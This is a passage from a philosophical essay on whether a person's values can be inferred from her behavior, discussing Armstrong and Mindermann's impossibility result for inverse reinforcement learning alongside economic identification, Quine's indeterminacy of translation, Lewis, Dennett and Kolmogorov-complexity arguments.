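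Suppose that an observer weights decompositions of Alice's policy in the same way, and that in the observer's language the intended pair takes ten bits more than its sign-flipped twin. The odds against the intended pair are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. In prediction, ten extra bits would lead to at most ten more bad predictions. Here the two pairs make the same predictions, so the observer never makes a mistake that would prompt a correction to the odds. In another language the intended pair might be ten bits shorter, and an observer who used that language would be just as confident of the opposite, with no observation to change that either. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that one could devise a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair. This would give the right answer, but whoever devised the language would already have to know it.

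Sterkenburg points out that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, that its guarantee depends on the observations coming from a computable source, and that the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence. A sufficiently perverse assumption about bread would therefore not be corrected within a human lifetime, but ten modestly informative observations are enough to correct an assumption that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

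Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the predictor's success, because a mixture of hypotheses is reliable with any starting weights, as long as the true hypothesis has some weight. This strengthens the case for treating Alice differently. People who disagree about which hypotheses are simple can still come to agree in their predictions, but their starting weights determine how they decompose her policy.

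### Estimation and identification

Economists have had a name for this difference since the 1940s. Tjalling Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) divided inference about economic behavior into two steps. *Estimation* goes from observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and more data make it more accurate. *Identification* goes from that distribution to the facts about behavior that explain it. To study identification separately, Koopmans assumed "a hypothetical knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations" and asked what an economist would still not know.

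The textbook example is a market. Each day an economist sees one price and one quantity sold, where demand meets supply. If both demand and supply shift from day to day, recording more days doesn't show how much people would have bought at some other price. If a drought changes what farmers can supply but not what people want to eat, the economist can see how buyers respond to the higher price. But the economist has to assume that the drought didn't change what people want to eat, because the prices and quantities alone don't show this.

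After estimating Alice's policy from her restaurant visits, an observer still has to infer her values from that policy, which is a problem of identification. Armstrong's reasoner with infinite data has Koopmans's hypothetical knowledge, and Theorem 1 describes how little that knowledge determines about an agent's values.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, defines the study of identification as asking what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) connects identification problems with what philosophers call underdetermination and argues that they are often a bigger obstacle than small samples. He criticizes researchers who pick one of the many hypotheses that fit their data and report an exact answer. He recommends reporting the whole range of answers that the data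 and some credible assumptions allow. Alice's behavior alone allows every possible reward function, so an honest report based only on it would be that she may want anything.

Economists often run into identification problems, so Alice's case is not unique, which gives Kokotajlo's side some support. But economists know these problems don't come from a shortage of data, and they don't try to solve them by collecting more of the same kind.

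Philosophers who study inquiry mathematically make a similar distinction. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, treat underdetermination in terms of the logical properties of sequences of evidence. The philosopher Kevin Kelly calls a question *locally* underdetermined if no finite part of the sequence settles it but the whole infinite sequence would. He calls it *globally* underdetermined if even the infinite sequence fits more than one answer.

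Whether all loaves nourish is a locally underdetermined question. Someone can believe that they do until a poisonous one turns up, and then stop believing it. This person is never certain that bread is safe, but ends up with the right answer in every possible world and changes their mind at most once. Kelly thinks such a reversal is nothing to be ashamed of, because no method could find the truth and also guarantee in advance that it would never err.

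Alice's values are globally underdetermined by her behavior. A world in which she wants to be healthy and a world in which her values and planner are both sign-flipped produce the same infinite sequence of meals. Any method will give the same answers in both worlds, so if it reaches the truth in one, it fails in the other. People who rely on induction can say that they will eventually correct their mistakes, but Alice's observer cannot.

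*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a version with probabilities and relates it to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose two worlds would produce the same archive of a person's past, but she would prefer a different action in each. A program that uses only the archive is as likely to recommend a given action in one world as in the other. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. No method can improve on this worst-case error rate, which the helper achieved by tossing a coin over whether to stock Alice's kitchen, and adding records of the same kind doesn't lower it.

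### Ambiguities that more watching removes

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to deal with. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy the best possible one. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the result, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

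(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − βP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by β. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy and under action *a*. The inequality means that the agent could never gain by taking action *a* once and then going back to its policy. Usually, many reward functions satisfy the inequality, including one that assigns a reward of zero to every situation.

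Amin and Singh call the harmless part of this ambiguity, such as doubling every score, *representational*. They call the rest *experimental*, and it exists because nobody has watched the agent in enough environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also put a smaller value on a square *y* that some of those routes cross. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, it values *y* as well, and the distances show roughly how much.

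An experimenter who could build any environment would need surprisingly few to work out an agent's values. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best situation, and the experimenter finds the worst in the same way. The agent then chooses between staying in some situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter learns where that situation lies between the two, and can do this for all situations at once. For 1,000 situations and a precision of one part in a thousand, about 30 environments are enough.

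The procedure depends on the agent choosing optimally. An experimenter who believed that the agent always picks the worst option could observe the same choices in the same 30 environments and infer the same scale upside down, with the same precision. Amin and Singh also have to exclude agents that value nothing from their guarantee, because such an agent might do anything and no series of experiments can rule one out.

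Economists who study choices over time have found a similar pattern. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider people who choose better options more often but not always. If we set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that such a person takes it, the rewards explain everything the person does in a given environment. This is the economists' version of "she wants exactly what she does", and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that richer data from the same environment cannot remove ambiguities of this type.

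Economists hold the planner fixed, so observing choices in a different environment can narrow the gap. A reward function that fits one environment may predict the wrong choices in another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant. With Alice, nobody holds the planner fixed, and her sign-flipped twin makes the same choices as she does in every new environment.

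This can matter for policy. Denmark taxes new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so its history provides little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought under the existing tax. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would raise more revenue, reduce pollution and make most people better off. If Denmark adopted the reform, it could check the revenue and the pollution. But if Danes had the opposite preferences and reliably bought the cars they liked least, they would buy the same cars, pay the same taxes and burn the same fuel. Only the prediction that most people would be better off would be wrong, and no sales figures would reveal the error.

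### When the agent's rationality is unknown

Recent work on agents whose rationality is unknown makes progress by limiting how irrational they can be. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies players in two-person games whose choices depend on the payoffs divided by a *temperature* τ. A player with a low temperature nearly always picks the better option, and one with a high temperature plays almost at random. Multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same positive number doesn't change a player's behavior, so a careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

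Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the payoffs. They prove that, under some further conditions, the players' choices then determine both the payoffs and the temperature, with an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. Even if they fix the wrong size, they recover the relative importance of the factors that the payoffs depend on.

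This is a real result about unknown rationality, but it requires a positive temperature. Choices depend only on payoffs divided by temperature, so reversing the sign of both also leaves behavior unchanged. A player with a negative temperature tends to pick the worse option. This is the sign-flipped pair again, which Virk and colleagues exclude when they define the temperature, before they look at any games.

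Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for people who err in many different ways. Somebody declares an upper limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible. That behavior then rules out every reward function under which it would fall short by more than the limit. Adding people can only shrink the set of reward functions that remain. Kim and colleagues prove that if the group's behavior is varied enough, this set can come close to the one an optimal person would have left, even if nobody in the group is nearly optimal.

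The method's results depend on the declared limits. Kim and colleagues measure shortfalls on a scale from 0 to 1, and observing a person with a limit of 1 rules out no values. If somebody sets a limit too low, the method may discard the true values. Each limit is an assumption about how irrational a person is, and Alice's observer doesn't know that.

The form of the irrationality matters as well as its amount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the ambiguity left in a reward function depends on how one assumes the agent turns rewards into actions. Earlier researchers assumed that people discount the future exponentially, by the same fraction for each year of delay. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay lowers a reward's value a lot and further delay lowers it much less, is probably closer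 to how people behave.

Behavior is still useful, as Alice's third situation shows. Suppose the observer allows only two planners, one that always picks the highest score and one that does so except when food is in view. Suppose also that a dessert is worth the same to Alice whether she sees a picture of it or only hears its name. If she orders from the photographs but declines when the waiter recites the menu, she cannot be following the first planner. The observer can conclude that she would rather not have dessert and that ordering it was a lapse. With these two assumptions, which most people would find reasonable, three observations are enough to reach the intended reading. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that some minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

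Sometimes people already know someone's values and can use behavior to learn the rest, such as what the person believes. Rawat and Rust mention economists who studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. The economists assumed that a server wants to win the game, rather than inferring it from the serves. With some further assumptions, they could infer what servers believe about their chances of winning with each kind of serve. The argument from likelihoods is about behavior alone, and it leaves open whether people could learn what Alice wants from another source, such as her brain.

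## The view that there is no fact for the evidence to reveal

The odds between two readings of Alice would also stay the same forever if neither reading were true. Asking whether she really wants to be healthy or really wants sweets assumes that one answer is right and that the evidence fails to show which. A more radical view is that nothing about Alice makes either answer right. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy* and distinguish it from underdetermination, where the question may have an answer that nobody can find.

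Armstrong took this view in his exchange with Kokotajlo, writing that people choose to treat someone as a planner with a reward function, and that this decomposition "is not a natural fact about the world". The closest precedent is an argument about language by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Its critics replied, much as Kokotajlo did to Armstrong, that Quine had found only the ordinary gap between evidence and theory.

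### Two translators, one language

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", then says "Gavagai?" when other animals appear and notes whether the speaker agrees. Later she splits longer sentences into words, guesses at their meanings, and revises her guesses when conversations go badly.

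In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1990) says the translator has to assume that the speakers think much as she does, so she avoids translations that give them absurd beliefs. She also avoids giving their language an absurdly complicated grammar, and she has no rule for how much of one absurdity to accept in order to avoid the other. Alice's observer faces a similar choice between attributing strange values to Alice and attributing a strange planner to her.

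Quine's thesis was that two linguists could produce translation manuals that lead them to expect exactly the same behavior, although each manual contains translations that the other linguist would reject. Neither linguist would have made a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine meant there is no single correct meaning to discover, not that meanings are hard to discover.

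The rabbit example illustrates only the milder part of this. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so a speaker who assents to "Gavagai?" might be talking about either. A linguist who chooses rabbit parts can adjust her translation of other words so that her translation of each whole sentence is still correct. Quine thought this much was indisputable. His controversial claim was that linguists could also translate whole sentences differently, and compensate by translating other sentences differently.

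He discusses an example by G. J. Massey that works almost exactly like Alice's sign-flipped pair. Suppose a speaker volunteers a sentence that the usual manual translates as "It is raining and it is cold". Massey's rival manual translates it as "It is not raining or it is not cold", and takes the speaker to be denying it. Denying the second sentence amounts to asserting the first, so the rival manual fits the speaker's behavior equally well. It reverses both what every sentence means and what speakers are doing when they utter one. A linguist who confused only "yes" with "no" would soon find that the translations didn't fit the speaker's behavior, but reversing everything avoids that mismatch.

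Quine called this "a gratuitous reversal of the translator's conventional orientation", and most people would say the same of the sign-flipped Alice. But a convention about where translators start is not evidence about the speakers, and Quine himself held that a translator must "impose about as much as he discovers".

### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1969 that this was only the underdetermination of theory by evidence, applied to linguistics. Linguists go beyond their data, as physicists do. Chomsky regarded behavior as evidence and the speaker's mind as the thing to be explained. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports his view that calling psychology a behavioral science is like calling physics a science of meter readings. Martin and Smith (1974) likewise trace one kind of indeterminacy to the guesswork in getting from observation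 to theory, and point out that Quine finds this guesswork in every other kind of theory too.

In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn sides with Chomsky, using an example from physics. Space might be as Einstein described it whenever anyone runs a test and as Newton described it the rest of the time. No observation could rule this out, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about what space is like. McGinn thinks it is no more credible to conclude that there is no fact about what people mean.

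Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, replied from a premise that many of his opponents accepted, that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still fit every possible observation. Suppose we adopt A, and then meet a foreign physicist whose reports of observations we can translate. One translation manual might have him believing A and another might have him believing B, and the two might be about equally awkward. New experiments would not help us choose between the manuals, because A and B predict the same results. Asking him would not help either, because he would answer in his own language and both manuals would translate the answer. Quine therefore called the indeterminacy of translation additional to the underdetermination of physics, since we would still have to decide which theory the physicist believes after choosing our own.

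Quine also denied that brain research would reveal what the physicist really believes, since he doubted that the question had any significance. His doubt came from a strict standard for what counts as a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought there is a fact of the matter only where there is a physical difference. Temperature meets this standard, because the average energy of a body's molecules determines its temperature. Quine thought translation does not, because both manuals would still fit even if we fixed the position of every particle in the universe.

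The weakest part of the argument is the claim that such manuals exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a good translation has to preserve the links between a speaker's sentences as well as their links to observations, and two manuals that did both might differ very little. Nobody has produced a natural example, and Quine later called the thesis a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann have a stronger case on this point than Quine did, because they proved that rival decompositions exist.

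Skeptics about values are worse placed to take the next step, from "all the rivals fit the behavior" to "none of them is true". Quine took that step with language because children learn to speak by watching other people and being corrected by them. He concluded that there is nothing in meaning beyond what behavior can show. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains the idea by contrasting reference with fatherhood. "This man is that child's father" reports a relation in nature that holds whether or not anyone can detect it. For Quine, to say that a Frenchman's word "lapin" refers to rabbits is only to recommend a way of pairing his words with ours that fits his behavior. If two pairings fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. George observes that Quine assumed this view of reference more than he defended it.

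People learn to speak by watching others and being corrected, but nobody learns to be hungry that way. So someone could accept everything Quine said about meaning and still think that Alice's desires are states she is in, and that her behavior reveals them imperfectly.

### Whether physics is better off

Quine's position required that there be a fact of the matter in physics but not in translation, and several critics attacked that distinction. Richard Rorty argued in 1972 that there is a fact of the matter in both. Roger Gibson, who was not convinced by Chomsky or Rorty, found a different difficulty in 1986. It concerns two complete theories of the universe that agree about every observation but contradict each other. Quine had said in some places that only one of them would be true and in others that both would be. If only one is true, something that no observation could reveal makes it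 true, which is awkward for an empiricist. If both are true, physics is in the same position as translation, and Quine loses his distinction.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine admitted that he had gone back and forth on whether to call two theories true when they fit the evidence equally well, and decided that this was a question of words. He still distinguished the underdetermination of theory from the indeterminacy of translation. He was prepared to believe that the physical world exceeds what humans can find out about it, but he thought that a translation can be right or wrong only about how speakers are disposed to behave. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) also defends the distinction, and concludes that Quine's definitive arguments for indeterminacy rest on his behaviorism and not on his physicalism. If that is right,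 his case depends on behaviorism, the premise that is hardest to extend from what people mean to what they want.

Peterson (1984), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, traces the dispute over Quine's thesis. Some critics call the thesis "true, but innocent", because they think it is just scientific underdetermination in linguistics. Quine's supporters reply that facts make scientific claims true or false, whether or not anyone can know those facts, but that there are no such facts in semantics. The critics answer that there are, and that linguists study them. The supporters respond that linguists constantly appeal to "meanings", so their subject is as suspect as translation. Each side is now assuming what the other denies. Peterson thinks the critics should have argued from quantum mechanics, which appears to have indeterminacies of its own.

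Quine himself mentions a possible example. If two particles of the same kind can each be in either of two places, and there is always a fact about which particle is which, they can be arranged in four ways: both in the first place, both in the second, or one in each, in either order. If these four arrangements are equally probable, there will be one particle in each place half the time. For some kinds of particle, including photons, physicists get the right predictions by counting only three equally probable arrangements, with one particle in each place a third of the time. Quine took results like these to suggest that swapping the two particles makes no difference even in principle.

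This helps the critics, since it suggests that a question can lack an answer in physics too. But while the measured frequencies give physicists a reason to doubt that there is a fact about which photon is which, Alice's behavior gives no similar reason to doubt that there is a fact about her values. She would behave identically whether one reading of her were true or none were. Her behavior also cannot favor one reading over another. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about her values has to argue for it from an account of what values are.

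### What kind of fact a value would be

Theorem 1 does not supply that argument. Its observer knows a policy, and two people with physically different brains could have the same policy. By Quine's own standard, that difference might make one reading true of one person and another reading true of the other. He thought most statements about what people believe are factual in this way, because states of the nerves underlie them. One exception he gave was belief in the essential nobility of man, which is hard to distinguish from lip service. "Alice wants to eat healthily" sounds more like the ordinary cases than the exception.

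Armstrong's two-button machine is closer to what Quine had in mind, because someone who has read its whole program can still give three different accounts of what it wants. But the machine may be too simple to want anything, in which case we can learn little about people from it.

Kokotajlo gave another reason to expect indeterminacy. He suspected that a better theory of the brain would have many components rather than dividing neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. He thought these debates might be intractable because they might depend on subjective or philosophical considerations. If so, a complete physical description of Alice would include neither her values nor her mistakes, and people would have to decide which component to call "values".

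Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point when they compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" and put the reward function on the "ought" side. That placement is not quite right, because "Alice wants to eat healthily" describes Alice, and someone can believe it while thinking that she ought to eat more cake. An observer makes an "ought" claim by calling the dessert a lapse, which implies that she should have declined it by her own standards. A purely descriptive remark about her planner, such as that she takes food when she can see it, is equally true if we interpret her as wanting the dessert.

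Even where the comparison with Hume's is-ought gap fits, it does not show that there is no fact about Alice's values. Many philosophers agree that no description of the world entails a moral conclusion, but still believe that some moral conclusions are true. Hume's point was about deduction, and he also argued that we cannot deduce that bread will nourish us in the future from the fact that it has in the past. The comparison therefore supports the claim that observers of Alice need an assumption to infer her values, which Kokotajlo never disputed.

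### When the best interpretation is correct by definition

Perhaps the interpretation itself can determine what Alice wants. David Lewis's account of laws of nature didn't help with her values earlier, but he had a separate account of minds. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how we could work out what Karl believes and desires. His answer was to look for the interpretation that best satisfies certain principles. Roughly, Karl should mostly believe and want what would be reasonable for someone with his history, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

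Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, adds that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". On this view, to desire fame is to be in a state to which the best scheme assigns that desire. There is therefore a right answer about what someone desires, even though there is no further fact behind the interpretation.

Lewis's principles for minds are more demanding than his test for laws of nature. Extended over Alice's whole life, the sign-flipped reading would have her longing to be burned, hungry and friendless, and bungling it nearly every day. Few of those desires would be reasonable, and hardly anything she did would have a reason behind it. If she has no values, she has no reasons at all. Lewis could therefore accept Theorem 1 and still hold that most of the rivals are false, because the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative would be part of what it means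 to want something. (Whether an interpreter could really recover desires in this way is disputed, and Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue that the attempt to do it with decision theory leads to a trilemma.)

Lewis also judged schemes by how well they work for a whole kind of creature. He compared people to mass-produced pocket calculators in which a certain circuit state means that a particular number is in register 17. If that state no longer does its usual job in one faulty calculator, we still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, a very odd person might desire fame because her brain is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in nearly everyone else. Comparing Alice with other people could help an observer who has seen too little of her. It would not rule out the sign-flipped reading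 without the principles about reasonable desires, since one can flip the signs for all humans as easily as for her.

More than one interpretation may satisfy the principles equally well. Perhaps Alice wants to be healthy and gave in to the photographs, or perhaps she just likes dessert in restaurants and does not care for boxed sweets. Both readings make decent sense of her. If they tie, Lewis says that her attitudes are indeterminate wherever the two conflict. He offers two ways to describe them. We can credit her only with what both readings include, which means saying that she prefers to leave the shop without sweets and saying nothing about the dessert. Or we can credit her with everything in either reading, which means saying that she both wants the dessert and wants to decline it. The second option sounds contradictory, though people often describe temptation that way.

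Daniel Dennett thought that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by taking the *intentional stance* toward it. This means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. People do this with chess computers as well as with one another. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict behavior about equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the real one.

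Armstrong described his planners and reward functions as an intentional stance too, but said that Dennett attributes desires to people to predict them, whereas he does it to give them what they want. The change of purpose makes the stance harder to test. Prediction can show that one stance works better than another while we are still learning about Alice. For instance, "She wants exactly what she does" is useless for predicting what she will do somewhere new. But a sign-flipped account, in which she wants the opposite of what we usually suppose and always acts against her desires, predicts her behavior equally well, and Dennett excludes it only by assuming at the outset that she is rational. Satisfying her desires gives no independent test at all, because we would need to know what she wants before we could tell whether she had got it.

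### The "true" decomposition

Armstrong and Mindermann sometimes write as if there were a fact to find. They say in their abstract that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish "the true decomposition" from others that lead to high regret, and a later heading refers to the genuine human reward function. If no decomposition is true, a preference for simplicity cannot be faulted for failing to identify the true one. It also becomes unclear what "high regret" means, since regret is always measured by a particular reward function.

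Theorem 1 still holds on this view, because it is only about which pairs produce a policy. Everitt and colleagues' result about regret also holds mathematically, but it loses its force as a warning. A helper who fills Alice's cupboards with sweets does badly by the reward function in the intended reading, but if that function is no more hers than its opposite, it is hard to say what she has lost. Probabilities also become puzzling. An observer who gave a probability of 5/6 to Alice's preferring to leave without sweets was giving it to something that might be true, but if there is no fact about what she prefers, the 5/6 could only be a measure of how much the observer had decided to let that preference count.

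The obvious repair is to let human judgment set the standard. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable pair as one "compatible with human judgements about rationality", so a "true" account of a person could mean the one careful people would give. Similarly, a child can misspell a word even though only human convention makes a spelling correct.

But people agree much less about rationality than about spelling. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and other research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

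The most telling example is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, you can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second choice, you can have an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people go for the five million. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so on the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who preferred the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of one million. Either these people are making a mistake, which belongs in the planner, or they care about not missing out on a sure thing, which belongs in the reward function. People disagreed about which answer was rational when the psychologists Paul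 Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them, and some changed their minds when the psychologists argued for one of the answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a decomposition of behavior into a planner and a reward function carries information about the culture, personality and history of whoever makes it, and even about how somebody phrased the question. They use this to argue that any reasonable pair must be complicated, but the same inference is at least as good a reason to doubt that there is a single intended pair.

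The disagreement has limits. People who argue about Allais's gambles do not suppose that anyone is trying to end up with nothing. Bostrom suggests in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that the indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree and probably not very high, and the same could be true of values. Lewis's first rule for ties would then give a moderate version of the view, in which there is a fact exactly where careful judges agree. It would be a fact that Alice does not want to be ill, but there might be no fact about whether she wanted the dessert.

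On this version, an observer could learn a good deal about Alice's values by ordinary induction from how people judge cases like hers. But no survey could establish that their judgments are the right standard. Someone who preferred the sign-flipped reading could know all the verdicts people would ever give about Alice and still regard them as one more human habit to explain.

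## Whether simplicity settles scientific theories but not values

Physicists do not keep every theory that fits their observations. They reject a law that merely lists every event, for example, because it is far too complicated. If the same preference for simplicity picked out the intended interpretation of Alice's behavior, her observers would need no assumptions that physicists don't also make. Kokotajlo thought it might. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity favors the wrong interpretations, and they say this distinguishes their result from other No Free Lunch theorems.

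### Measuring simplicity by program length

They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some chosen programming language, that outputs a description of x. A million nines in a row have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million dice rolls almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of rolls. The decimal digits of √2 look as patternless as dice rolls, but a few lines of code generate them.

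Solomonoff's simplicity prior uses this measure to assign starting weights of 2⁻ᴷ. Under such a prior, a pair that is ten bits more complex than another starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, and a pair that is twenty bits more complex starts with odds of about a million to one against it.

No program can calculate K for every object. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof, a precise version of the paradox of "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than thirteen words", a phrase that defines that integer in ten. If some program could calculate K, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But by definition, no short program can output a string that complex.

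Anyone can show that an object is simple by writing a short program for it. Showing that an object is complex requires a proof that no short program for it exists, and there is no general method for finding such a proof. This matters for Alice because Armstrong and Mindermann claimed both that the degenerate pairs are simple and that the intended pair is complex. They could support the first claim by writing programs, but the second needed a different kind of argument.

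### Building the degenerate pairs

Adding a few instructions to any program that outputs a pair (p, R) compatible with Alice's policy turns it into a program that outputs a degenerate pair. The added instructions apply p to R to get the policy π, then build the degenerate pair from π.

| Degenerate pair | What the instructions do with π |
|---|---|
| Has no values | Make a planner that returns π whatever it receives, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere |
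| Wants exactly what she does | Make a reward function that gives 1 to the action π selects and 0 to every other, and attach a planner that picks the highest score |
| Reliably acts against what she wants | Do the same, then reverse the signs of the planner and the reward function |

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a draft of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) wrote out such programs in a few lines each. Picking the highest score, for example, takes only a loop that compares each action with the best one so far. The sign-flipped pair is even easier, needing only a minus sign in front of p and another in front of R.

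Let c be the most bits that any of these conversions can add to a pair's length. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a language reasonable if its c is intuitively small.

**Proposition 7.** Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

*Proof.* Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and convert it. The conversion adds at most c bits.

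**Proposition 8.** The intended pair and its sign-flipped twin differ in length by at most c bits.

*Proof.* Flipping the signs adds at most c bits. Flipping them again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits.

The number c depends on the language, not the person, as Armstrong noted in his plainer version of the argument. The degenerate pairs therefore stay equally close to the minimum however complicated human values are. Rohin Shah, who introduced that version in a series on value learning, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it suggested, but did not prove, that the other complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

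Both proofs are correct, but pairs of nearly equal length can still differ greatly in probability. If c is 10, the intended pair could be a thousand times more or less probable than its twin under Proposition 8. Under Proposition 7, the intended pair could be the shortest of all, with each degenerate pair up to ten bits longer. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described the simplest explanations of human behavior as ones like "humans are fully rational", but the propositions show only that such explanations are close to the simplest.

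### Whether the intended pair could be the shortest

Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, but pointed out that this is consistent with what he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. A program for "she wants exactly what she does" has to contain the policy. If the shortest way to write the policy is to apply the intended planner to the intended values, the degenerate program must contain both, plus its own instructions, so it is longer than the program for the intended pair.

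Suppose Alice visits a thousand restaurants and shops, and in each she either takes something sweet or does not. Listing her choices takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the intended pair takes 200 bits, and turning any program for her choices into a degenerate pair takes ten more. If no program shorter than 200 bits generates her choices, each degenerate pair takes 210 bits, and the prior favors the intended pair over each of them by 1,024 to 1.

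But a shorter program may exist. The rule "She takes sweets when she can see them and not otherwise" fits every choice without mentioning health or any other value. If a program for this rule takes 180 bits, the degenerate pairs take 190, and the odds become 1,024 to 1 against the intended pair.

Kokotajlo therefore hypothesizes that the shortest description of a person's behavior includes their values. For Alice's thousand choices about sweets, values seem to make the description longer than necessary. It is harder to tell whether this holds for her whole life, because a rule about visible sweets does not explain why she jogs, reads labels and sees a dentist, while "she wants to be healthy" helps to explain all three.

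Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the intended pair is not close to the shortest (Conjecture 9), but they supported this only informally. They first pointed out that human irrationality is intricate. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to state how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Feeling that we understand such lapses well doesn't show that they are simple to specify, since people also find social life easy, yet nobody finds it easy to program.

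Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since the policy is very complex too. The anchoring example supports him. Alice pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, and how much more is part of her behavior, so every compatible pair has to include it, even the one in which she has no values.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the intended pair of planner and reward function contains information that is not in the policy, because people from different cultures would divide the same policy differently. Kokotajlo called it a fallacy to conclude from this that the pair is more complex than the policy, because any way of generating something contains information that the thing itself does not. For instance, a verbal description of a long row of nines is shorter than the row, but it also contains the spelling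 of "digits". Armstrong answered that this kind of extra information depends on how the program is written, whereas a planner and a reward function imply the same biases however they are written.

Their remaining argument was that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that gets from behavior to values. Economists do have one, revealed preference, but it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not want to reach it. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists have not found a complete theory either, and do not search by trying programs in order of length. Many people are still confident that the shortest program that fits all the data would be the true one. The long failure to find a simple procedure is also weak evidence that none exists, because someone who had never heard of square roots could study the digits of √2 for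 years without finding the few lines of code that produce them.

### What counts as an error, and by how much

In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong relied mainly on the claim that the intended pair specifies which of a person's acts are errors. He and Mindermann had expressed this in their draft with a *bias function*,

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a),

which takes the score of what the person does in situation s and subtracts the best score available there. On the intended reading, Alice's bias function is −2 at the restaurant and 0 at the shop. Flipping the signs makes it 0 at the restaurant and −2 at the shop. If she has no values, or wants exactly what she does, it is 0 in both places, and if she reliably acts against what she wants, it is −1 in both.

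So the degenerate pairs have constant bias functions, which can be written very briefly. The intended pair's bias function varies from one situation to the next over a whole life. It marks an error when Alice pays more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number, but not when she pays more because the chocolate tastes better.

A short program can compute both the policy and the bias function from the intended pair. If it takes at most c bits, then

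K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − c.

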